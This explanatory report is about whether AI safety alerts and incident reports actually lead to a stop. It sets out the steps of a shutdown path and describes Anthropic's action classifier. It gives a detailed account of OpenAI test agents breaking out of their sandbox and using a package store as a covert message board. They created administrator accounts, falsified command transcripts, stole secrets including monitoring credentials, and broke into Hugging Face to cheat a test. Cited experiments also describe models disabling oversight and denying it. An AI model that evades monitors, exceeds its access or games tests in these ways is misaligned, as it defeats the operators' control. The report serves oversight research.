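# Whether safety alerts and incident reports stop AI systems, and what a verified shutdown path would require

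## What separates monitoring an AI system from being able to stop it?

AI companies watch their systems for dangerous behaviour, and some laws require them to tell a regulator when something has gone wrong. An alert is a signal, from software or a person, that a system may be behaving dangerously. An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event, given to a company, a regulator or the public. Stopping the system also requires somebody to act on this information in a way that reaches everything still running. The shutdown path is the whole chain from the first warning to a confirmed halt, whereas "kill switch" refers only to the mechanism that halts the system.

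An escalator accident shows the difference in a simple machine. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. None of the riders who walked past him pressed the marked red stop button within their reach, although anyone can press it in an emergency, according to a transit authority statement quoted by Braddish in *Escalator accident*. The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call* reports that the first emergency call came about 18 minutes after the fall, and that a transit worker pressed the button more than 22 minutes after the fall. McCluskey died ten days later. The authority inspected the escalator and found no defects.

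The warning was visible from the first minute, and a surveillance camera recorded it. The stop mechanism worked too, but nobody used it until more than twenty minutes later. Most of that time passed before anyone reported anything, and about four more minutes passed between the report and someone pressing the button.

The same escalator trapped a second rider on 31 July. This time, WHDH (2026) reported, the person ahead hit the button, and the rider had a hand injury. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that the escalator stopped within about two minutes, and that the authority had meanwhile run a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. The machine and the button had not changed, but it is hard to know from one case whether the campaign made the difference.

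Stops go unused in aviation as well as on escalators. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required it. Making a stop easy to use also creates risks. An emergency stop can throw escalator riders off their feet, and Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

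### What there is to stop

An "AI system" can mean several things. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers stored in files. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights. Anyone who copies the files has the model, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copy.

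A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company operates, and customers send it requests over a network. The operator can refuse those requests. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools, such as a command line or a browser. The harness is ordinary software that connects the model to these tools, passing instructions to the model and carrying out the actions its output specifies. Perez gives the example of an email, where the model only produces text containing a request to send it, and the program holding the email account sends it. An operator can therefore halt an agent without the model's cooperation by ending the program, closing the account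 or revoking the credential (the password or digital key) that the program uses. This argument assumes that the operator knows about every program and credential the agent is using.

Monitoring means observing what a system does, with or without the power to change it. Control is the working ability to limit, pause or end what the system does. Song and colleagues use "control" to mean monitoring and intervention together, so a company that can see everything its agents do but cannot revoke any of their credentials has only the monitoring part.

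### The links of a shutdown path

The shutdown path has seven steps: detect, verify, decide, act, reach every running part, confirm, and restart only on stated conditions. Suppose a company's agent starts copying customer records to an outside server. A network alarm goes off (detect). The engineer on call checks whether this is the nightly backup (verify). It isn't, so someone has to accept the consequences of halting a system that other people depend on, and the engineer may not have the authority to do that (decide). Someone with that authority orders the agent's process to be stopped (act).

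Ending an agent's main process may leave a good deal running. If the agent has started two helper agents and scheduled a job for three o'clock, and its database key still works, ending the main process deals with one item out of five, a coverage of 20%. Perez likewise observes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

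Confirmation means checking from outside that the activity has ended, in this case by looking at the network traffic and the database's own log. The agent's own report is poor evidence, because in experiments that Perez reviews, models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when researchers confronted them. The company also has to confirm that the halted system and whatever depends on it are in a safe state, meaning that they do no further harm. An agent halted halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both wrong. Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled wind-down for a similar reason.

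A shutdown path also needs stated conditions for restarting the system. Without them, the first person inconvenienced by the outage will switch it back on. Anthropic's June withdrawal is an example of a restart handled differently. The company restored access in stages over nineteen days, after training a filter that blocked the safeguard bypass on which the government had based its order.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a policy explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, turns much of this chain into questions for an official about to order a shutdown. Where does the incident originate? What is the least disruptive mechanism that will halt it? Who owns that mechanism, and how can the official contact them? How will anyone verify the result? The question about contact is easy to overlook, but the owner may be a cloud company or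 network operator that had no part in building the AI and hasn't heard of the incident when the official calls.

A chain like this is less reliable than its individual links. If each of the first six links works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path produces a confirmed stop only about 74% of the time. Real links don't fail independently, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows why testing the switch alone doesn't reveal much about the whole path.

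### Reviewing actions afterwards, or holding them first

Some monitoring reads what an agent has already done. Other checks hold each action until something or someone approves it.

OpenAI's monitor for its own internal coding agents, as the company described it in March 2026, reviews each session after it ends. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it examines both the agent's tool use and its written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. The review comes within 30 minutes of the session's end, so if an agent does something dangerous ten minutes into a six-hour session, the alert can arrive six hours and twenty minutes after the act. The agent never has to wait for the monitor, and a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time. OpenAI eventually plans to shorten the delay until the monitor can evaluate actions before they run.

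Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that holds risky commands from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, until a second model, the classifier, has judged them. The harness runs a command only after this check. File reads skip it because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, including web requests and launching helper agents. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards a bad decision. Its first pass gives a fast yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass runs only if the first blocks, and it reasons about the same material at length.

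Anthropic tested this two-pass classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That is only about nine of the 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

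Accepting more misses reduces the number of wrongful blocks. Over a session of 500 checked calls, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% means about 42 wrongful blocks, and a rate of 0.4% means two. If each wrongful block ended the session, only about one session in seven would finish even at the lower rate. So in auto mode, a blocked agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in all, the software halts the agent and calls a human, or ends the process if no human is attending. Blocking an action therefore doesn't necessarily stop the agent, and a dangerous command that the classifier misses triggers neither a block nor a halt. Some of the product's checks only warn. When a helper agent returns its results and the classifier finds something suspicious in the helper's history, it attaches a warning and lets the results through.

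A person can hold actions for approval instead, and for a long time this was the default, but the evidence for it is poor. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). By subtraction, 110 got past both. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the practice it meant to replace, and testers in a practice environment have less to lose than engineers working on their own code. The effect of repetition is harder to dismiss. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes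 to live systems, which is sensible only if there are few enough prompts for people to read.

### The timing condition

A stop prevents serious harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time + confirmation time < time to serious harm

with both sides counted from the moment the dangerous activity begins. Verification falls under decision time. Stop time, the interval from the first alert to the confirmed end of the activity, is everything on the left after detection. One could object that confirmation doesn't belong in the sum, since the harm ends when the action takes effect, whether or not anyone has checked. But first attempts fail, and an operator who learns of the failure after the harm has no time for a second.

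Here are two cases with invented numbers. In one, a chatbot recommends a food supplement at a dose that damages the liver after about ten days. In the other, an agent issues a command that erases a company's customer database.

| | Chatbot giving bad advice | Agent deleting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | 5 seconds |
| Verification and decision | 1 day | 4 minutes |
| Action | 2 hours | 20 seconds |
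| Confirmation | 6 hours | 1 minute |
| Total | 4 days 8 hours | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Time to serious harm | 10 days | 8 seconds |

The chatbot's operator is slow but succeeds with more than five days to spare, provided the company also reaches the people who have already started on the supplement. The agent's operator fails despite being over a thousand times faster. Removing the human from the second case would not be enough, because even with no decision time the total is 85 seconds and only eight are available.

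Holding the command until it is approved helps because the eight seconds don't begin before then. The company can also allow more time before the loss becomes permanent. If the database keeps erased records recoverable for a day, five and a half minutes is soon enough to respond. Perez draws the same lesson from railways, where no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake at a given speed, but a speed limit can keep that distance short enough.

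Earlier detection could also help. Agents often drift towards a violation through a series of reasonable-looking steps, and Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead. At ten seconds a step, that is 37 seconds of warning, which is enough for an automatic block but not for a person to wake up and read the log. Slow harm can still be dangerous, because if no single step looks bad enough to raise an alert, detection can take longer than the rest of the response.

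### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that describing a stop as a button or switch leaves out most of what it requires, and proposes four questions to ask about a stop in any technology.

He calls what can be interrupted the technical affordance, which covers where a halt is possible, how quickly, and what damage the halt itself may do. An escalator can be stopped all at once, while an agent may allow a halt to just one of its several processes.

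Stopping an AI system requires someone with the authority to interrupt it. Anyone present may stop an escalator, but with an AI agent, the developer, the company deploying it and the cloud operator can each halt only a part, and the person nearest the danger may be unable to halt anything. Perez imagines an agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. An agent may also obey someone who has no authority over it. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

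People can disagree about what evidence justifies stopping an AI system, whereas anyone would stop an escalator with a man caught in it. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. The company answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Both sides agreed that access could be cut, but they disagreed about what would justify cutting it.

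The question of whose knowledge counts is the least familiar of the four. It is perhaps also the most awkward to answer when agents are involved, because the developer, the deployer and the user each see a different part of what happened. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, halted an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's test agents.

Perez argues more broadly that stopping an AI system is a legal and institutional practice more than a technical one. The escalator case supports him, because the button worked and a man still died. The database case counts against him, because no allocation of authority lets a person make a useful decision in eight seconds. Perez accepts that technology limits what rules can do, and concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. His four questions don't directly cover how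 anyone would know that the stop had worked. Feldgoise and colleagues include that question in their list, and it can be the hardest one to answer for an agent with helpers and scheduled jobs.

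## What did OpenAI's alerts stop in June and July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had received two alerts about such tests before the break-in and received a third six days after it ended. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the date of each alert and response, with times to the minute for the third.

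The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent attacks a practice target and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to find out the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service, called the package store in this report. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

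The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on those 198 and instead looked for ways to cheat. They targeted Hugging Face because it might hold solutions or clues to how the test was scored.

### A sighting in May and an alert in June

On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden access and saw an agent using the board. OpenAI does not describe any halt after that.

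The first of the three alerts came on Saturday 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries network connection points in turn to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

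OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so a port sweep from there could look like normal test activity. Tracing an alarm to a known test is reassuring if the worry is an outside hacker, but it should have been less so here because OpenAI had intended these agents to work in isolation, and their shared message board meant that isolation had already failed.

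The responders who let the run continue knew where the activity came from, but they probably did not know that the agents controlled the package store they were misusing. Agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves on the store on 26 June, the day before the alert. According to OpenAI, its staff found an unauthorised account only in the next investigation, on 5 July.

In June, detection worked and verification partly worked, but the process failed at the decision whether to end the run. The word "advised" leaves it unclear who had the authority to end it, and one of the reforms OpenAI announced in August is to settle who can stop a run. Two days after the alert, the agents ran their own code inside the package store for the first time, and they kept using the store heavily for most of another week.

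OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ on this point. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for the public, says they "should" have. Both add that this is with the benefit of hindsight. That caveat is fair for the May sighting but less so for 27 June, when the responders had the main facts.

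### An outage and a restart

The agents eventually drew attention by overloading the package store, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and staff trying to restore the service found the unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. Later that day they took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened.

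This was fast for a response to a compromised server. The server's having already failed may have helped. In June, staff could leave the test running without visible consequences, but they had to deal with the outage, and doing so uncovered the evidence.

OpenAI blocked the weakness the agents had used to gain control, removed the password they had shared, and reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes the store's software. It also paused some evaluations, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest of the new runs in METR's records had begun.

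The condition for restarting in July appears to have been that the known hole was closed, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. But that condition covered only the server, and the rebuild erased the agents' messages without changing what their model had learned. The research model had gone through training during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were available, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the habit of improvising channels between agents. By 16:01 on 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

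The 5 July stop covered the service and the credentials but not the source of the behaviour, and the restart came before anyone in charge understood that behaviour. OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. One team had seen the board in May and the 27 June responders had found it again, but that information didn't reach those leaders before the restart.

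### How Hugging Face ended the break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the agents' message board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, the agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server for the first time. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers, and by the next day they had administrator access to several groups of machines. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

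Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort through security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of several signals revealed the compromise. The software seems to have detected it late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own reconstruction, reports that several layers of its defences produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not receive the priority they should have, so nobody saw how the signals fit together while the agents were at work. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

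The security team then cut the intruders' network access. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in the police.

It did all this without knowing whose agents they were or which model ran them, since evicting an intruder from one's own network doesn't require identifying the intruder. To investigate the intrusion, its staff had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which they ran on their own machines.

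Hugging Face's lockout stopped the agents only on its own network. The remaining agents were still running at OpenAI, and METR's transcripts show some of them failing to get into Hugging Face. One noted that its credential no longer worked and reported this on the message board. Another thought the errors meant the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. A few hours before the lockout took effect, agents had also regained administrator control of OpenAI's rebuilt package store, and no alert brought this to OpenAI's attention for six days.

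Another stop had come in the middle of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board ended at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not discussed a common deadline, but it does not know what the process was. OpenAI lists no stop at that time.

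Whatever the cause, the loss of the coordinators shows what partial coverage can look like. Activity fell sharply, perhaps partly because the agents were finding little that helped them with the test, but the attack went on for more than 36 hours. Later on 12 July the surviving agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials and connected a machine they controlled to its private network, and just after midnight they copied its source code. The tools and passwords that earlier agents had shared were still on the message board, so that work remained available after the coordinators were gone.

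Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. This incident report reached OpenAI, the one company that could have shut the agents down. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. It did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after it had begun investigating a new alert on its network. Its responders asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package store, but neither company has explained when anyone first noticed it.

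The report of 16 July therefore stopped nothing. It described an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI read it as a possible victim.

### Five hours and thirty-four minutes

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the package store. At 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI lists these events between those two times.

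| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 h 00 min | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Agents create a highly privileged workload; a second one soon gains access to a copy of a machine's disk |
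| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account on the package store |
| 16:50 | 4 h 47 min | An agent replaces a session in the test environment with one it controls |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | An agent takes over connection points that other agents use in the test |
| 17:11 | 5 h 08 min | Workloads and disks that the agents created disappear in a clean-up |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents capture the flag and so solve the assigned challenge |
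| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The first event after the alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes later, so a stop that took effect within two and a half hours would have come before every escalation in the table. OpenAI's stop began more than five hours after the alert, when the agents had already finished their assigned task.

The cause of the delay is unclear. OpenAI writes that it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert". If so, most of the delay was verification. The alert didn't identify ExploitGym as the source, and responders made that connection afterwards. The alert also fired at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. All three alerts came at a weekend, though OpenAI doesn't link this to the speed of any response.

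The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't mention the agents using these credentials. If the agents had used them to disable the sensors, the responders would have lost part of their view of the network halfway through the response. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its own staff or the agents removed the workloads in the clean-up at 17:11.

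Earlier stops had also left usable material behind. In a separate run on the same day, agents based on another unreleased model found what agents involved in the earlier attacks had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. The agents in this run had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### From the evaluation to the last checkpoint

The figure of 5 hours and 34 minutes covers only the time until the stop began. OpenAI has not published a time for the confirmed end of the activity, so the total time it took to stop is unknown.

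In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the package store that had carried the agents' messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account that an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July remained until 00:55 the next morning, 7 hours and 18 minutes after the order to stop. Any agent still running, or any new one that found the password, could have used it.

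OpenAI first denied outbound network access to all workloads in the research environment. By the end of 20 July, it had also blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut the package store off from that environment. These steps dealt with the test and its surroundings, but the same models could also be running elsewhere, including in training runs and other experiments, so OpenAI still had to find everything else that used them.

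By 23 July, all workloads involving the family of research models "were reported shut down", in OpenAI's words, and staff had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) related to the family's main research model and models derived from it. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if all the family's workloads had ended by 23 July, the main model should have had none left to stop two days later. The earlier shutdown may have covered only certain kinds of work, or teams may have reported a shutdown that nobody had yet checked.

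In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day, staff shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, although the family's workloads had already counted as shut down for six days. The checkpoint was handling little traffic.

OpenAI doesn't say this last checkpoint did anything harmful, and a lightly used copy is easy to miss. But confirming that a model has stopped requires a list of every place it runs, and the discovery on 29 July shows that OpenAI's list was incomplete when it reported the family shut down. For the 19 July alert, the true stop time is somewhere between five and a half hours, when the first runs began to end, and ten days, when the last known copy went offline. After the 27 June alert, OpenAI took more than three weeks to begin the stop that lasted.

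The failure after 19 July was that OpenAI had no way to confirm quickly that its order to stop had reached everything. The decision to stop seems to have been firm, and the company accepted substantial setbacks to its research.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Nearly all of the information above about alerts and stops comes from OpenAI. The main outside evidence on the incident is a report by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

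METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined in, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. They were trying to learn how to fool a scoring program that they believed would check their methods. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so agents that had worked out the flag early could have submitted it.

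METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that showed one command when the agent's computer had run another. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read some record other than the transcripts METR received, but neither organization says so in its document. A monitor that relies on the list of commands should not assume that the list is accurate.

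The investigators could not examine the three alerts in depth. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the third alert and everything that followed it. The first two alerts fell within that period, but METR saw only one transcript from before the package store was rebuilt. By agreement, the review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

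METR acknowledges that the transcripts were so long it had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception in their work but could not rule it out.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, as part of a response that OpenAI directed. So no independent investigator has reported on why the on-call staff let the June run continue, or on when the last of the July runs ended. The failures OpenAI admits are embarrassing enough that there is little reason to doubt them. There is more reason for caution about what its account leaves out, which mostly concerns decisions.

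### Would better monitoring have stopped the break-in?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time. OpenAI was already monitoring the actions and written reasoning (chain of thought) of most of its internal coding agents. It had also monitored many training runs this way, but not these evaluations. The current system extends that monitoring more widely.

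This is believable as a claim about detection. The first leak from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for two days and using a message board for a day and a half. They also did little to disguise this in their reasoning. METR quotes one agent that had just come across the board: "Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents." (Artifactory is the package store's software.) METR also found that agents that wanted to falsify their command records showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning.

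The claim is somewhat weaker than it looks because OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and for its retrospective reviews it had improved their ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that occurred. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters a good deal in a test where every agent has instructions to hack something. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a hundred, 20,000 runs would produce 200 false alarms, and the security team would have to distinguish the real alarm from them.

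Even if the page had gone out and someone had read it promptly, the evidence from June suggests it would have alerted the security team to behaviour that its colleagues had already investigated and decided to tolerate. The June alert had given OpenAI about two weeks' notice of the break-in, far more than a day. It had also led responders to the same kind of behaviour that the new monitor would have flagged, with agents using the package store to communicate and move through the network. Staff knew this on 27 June and left the run going.

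The outcome would have depended on which of its two earlier responses OpenAI repeated. If the staff had acted as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the page, more than 18 hours before the first leak. That would probably have been enough time, even if some runs took a while to end. If they had acted as they did on 27 June, the agents would still have gone on to Hugging Face.

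The more hopeful version has some support. By 9 July the security team had just dealt with a serious compromise of the package store, which may have made it quicker to suspect the next one. An agent's own reasoning is also stronger evidence than a port sweep, since it can show that the agent knows it is breaking the rules. But OpenAI had approved the restart only two days earlier, and anyone who wanted to halt the tests again would have had to argue that the approval was a mistake.

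OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff had correctly traced the port sweep to a company test, ExploitGym. If they had considered that enough to call the alert false, the run would have continued under the new rule too.

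## How often does a reported incident end in a stop?

OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alarm to a company test and left the test running. Most publicly recorded incidents of harm from AI also end without a stop. Perez reviewed 1,213 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit maintains, and found no stop of any kind in 972 of them, or about 80%.

The database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone, or nearly did. Perez took the May 2026 edition, which held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Each model was given a summary and up to eight reports per incident, without the other's answers. The models classified whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would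 have been feasible. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 cases, which left 1,213.

Perez doesn't count an apology, a lawsuit or a later patch as a stop, or the withdrawal of a system after the harm is complete. That definition accounts for part of the 80%, because a fake video, for example, can do most of its damage before anyone complains. The definition is also hard to apply. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, yet Perez records no stop. He does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. Presumably he counted it because the tests were a continuing danger, although the same was true of the robots.

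### Who stopped the other fifth

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016, Microsoft voluntarily took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because Tay had begun posting racist messages. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

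The automatic cut-off, or kill switch, comes last, but this doesn't show that such switches work badly. A cut-off that works within a second leaves little harm and probably no news story. The database accepts near misses, but Perez concedes that it is less likely to include a success that got no publicity.

Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped. The share was 18% for simple tools, 23% for systems that help a person decide, and 32% for the systems Perez calls agentic, which include self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. The gap remains when he adjusts for the type of harm. He doesn't know whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. It may also matter that a fleet of cars has one operator, and often a regulator that can suspend its permit, whereas nobody controls every copy of a fake image.

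Only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political claim in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed to carry it out was missing. Perez found no incident where a stop was impossible.

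He then asked whether each case lacked technology or authority. The Tesla that drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016, killing the car's driver, lacked technology because its cameras could not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky. Authority was missing in the case of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it, and it stayed in use for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. He counted 506 of the 632 cases (80%) as lacking authority and 126 as lacking technology.

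The 80% legal share depends heavily on one coding convention. The models had to record the gap as legal whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spreading on platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez reasons that these cases lack a duty, enforceable across borders, to take the content down. That is defensible, but a reader could equally call the gap technical, because reliably screening out such content beforehand isn't technically feasible either. Both models cited the convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Moving those cases to the technical side would cut the legal share to 41%. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting 78 cases, which left the share at 68%.

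The pattern reverses for the systems that matter most to a shutdown path. Authority was the missing piece in only 20% of cases involving physical harm and 14% of cases involving agentic systems. The deepfake convention has little effect on these figures because most deepfake harms fall into other categories. But only 35 agentic cases lacked a necessary piece, and in 30 of them that piece was technology. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are weak evidence for any claim about the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

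### How far to trust the count

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two models that nearly always answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for the three questions was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, respectively. It tends to understate agreement when one answer dominates, as it does here, but 0.32 is still low.

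Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance, and when still in doubt, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument. Resolving the doubtful cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models had classified identically, that share was 82.6%. The 80% figure is therefore fairly reliable as a description of the database. The split between missing technology and missing authority is weaker and has no agreement figure. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Perez changed five classifications when he reread 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed.

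A larger problem is that the database contains only reported incidents. At least two break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models had already happened when Perez took his copy in May 2026, but nobody could have entered them because Anthropic didn't know about them until the summer. Counting such incidents would raise the share without a stop, while counting successful stops that nobody publicised would lower it. The 80% therefore can't be used as the probability that a dangerous AI system will keep running.

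### Nineteen days without Fable 5

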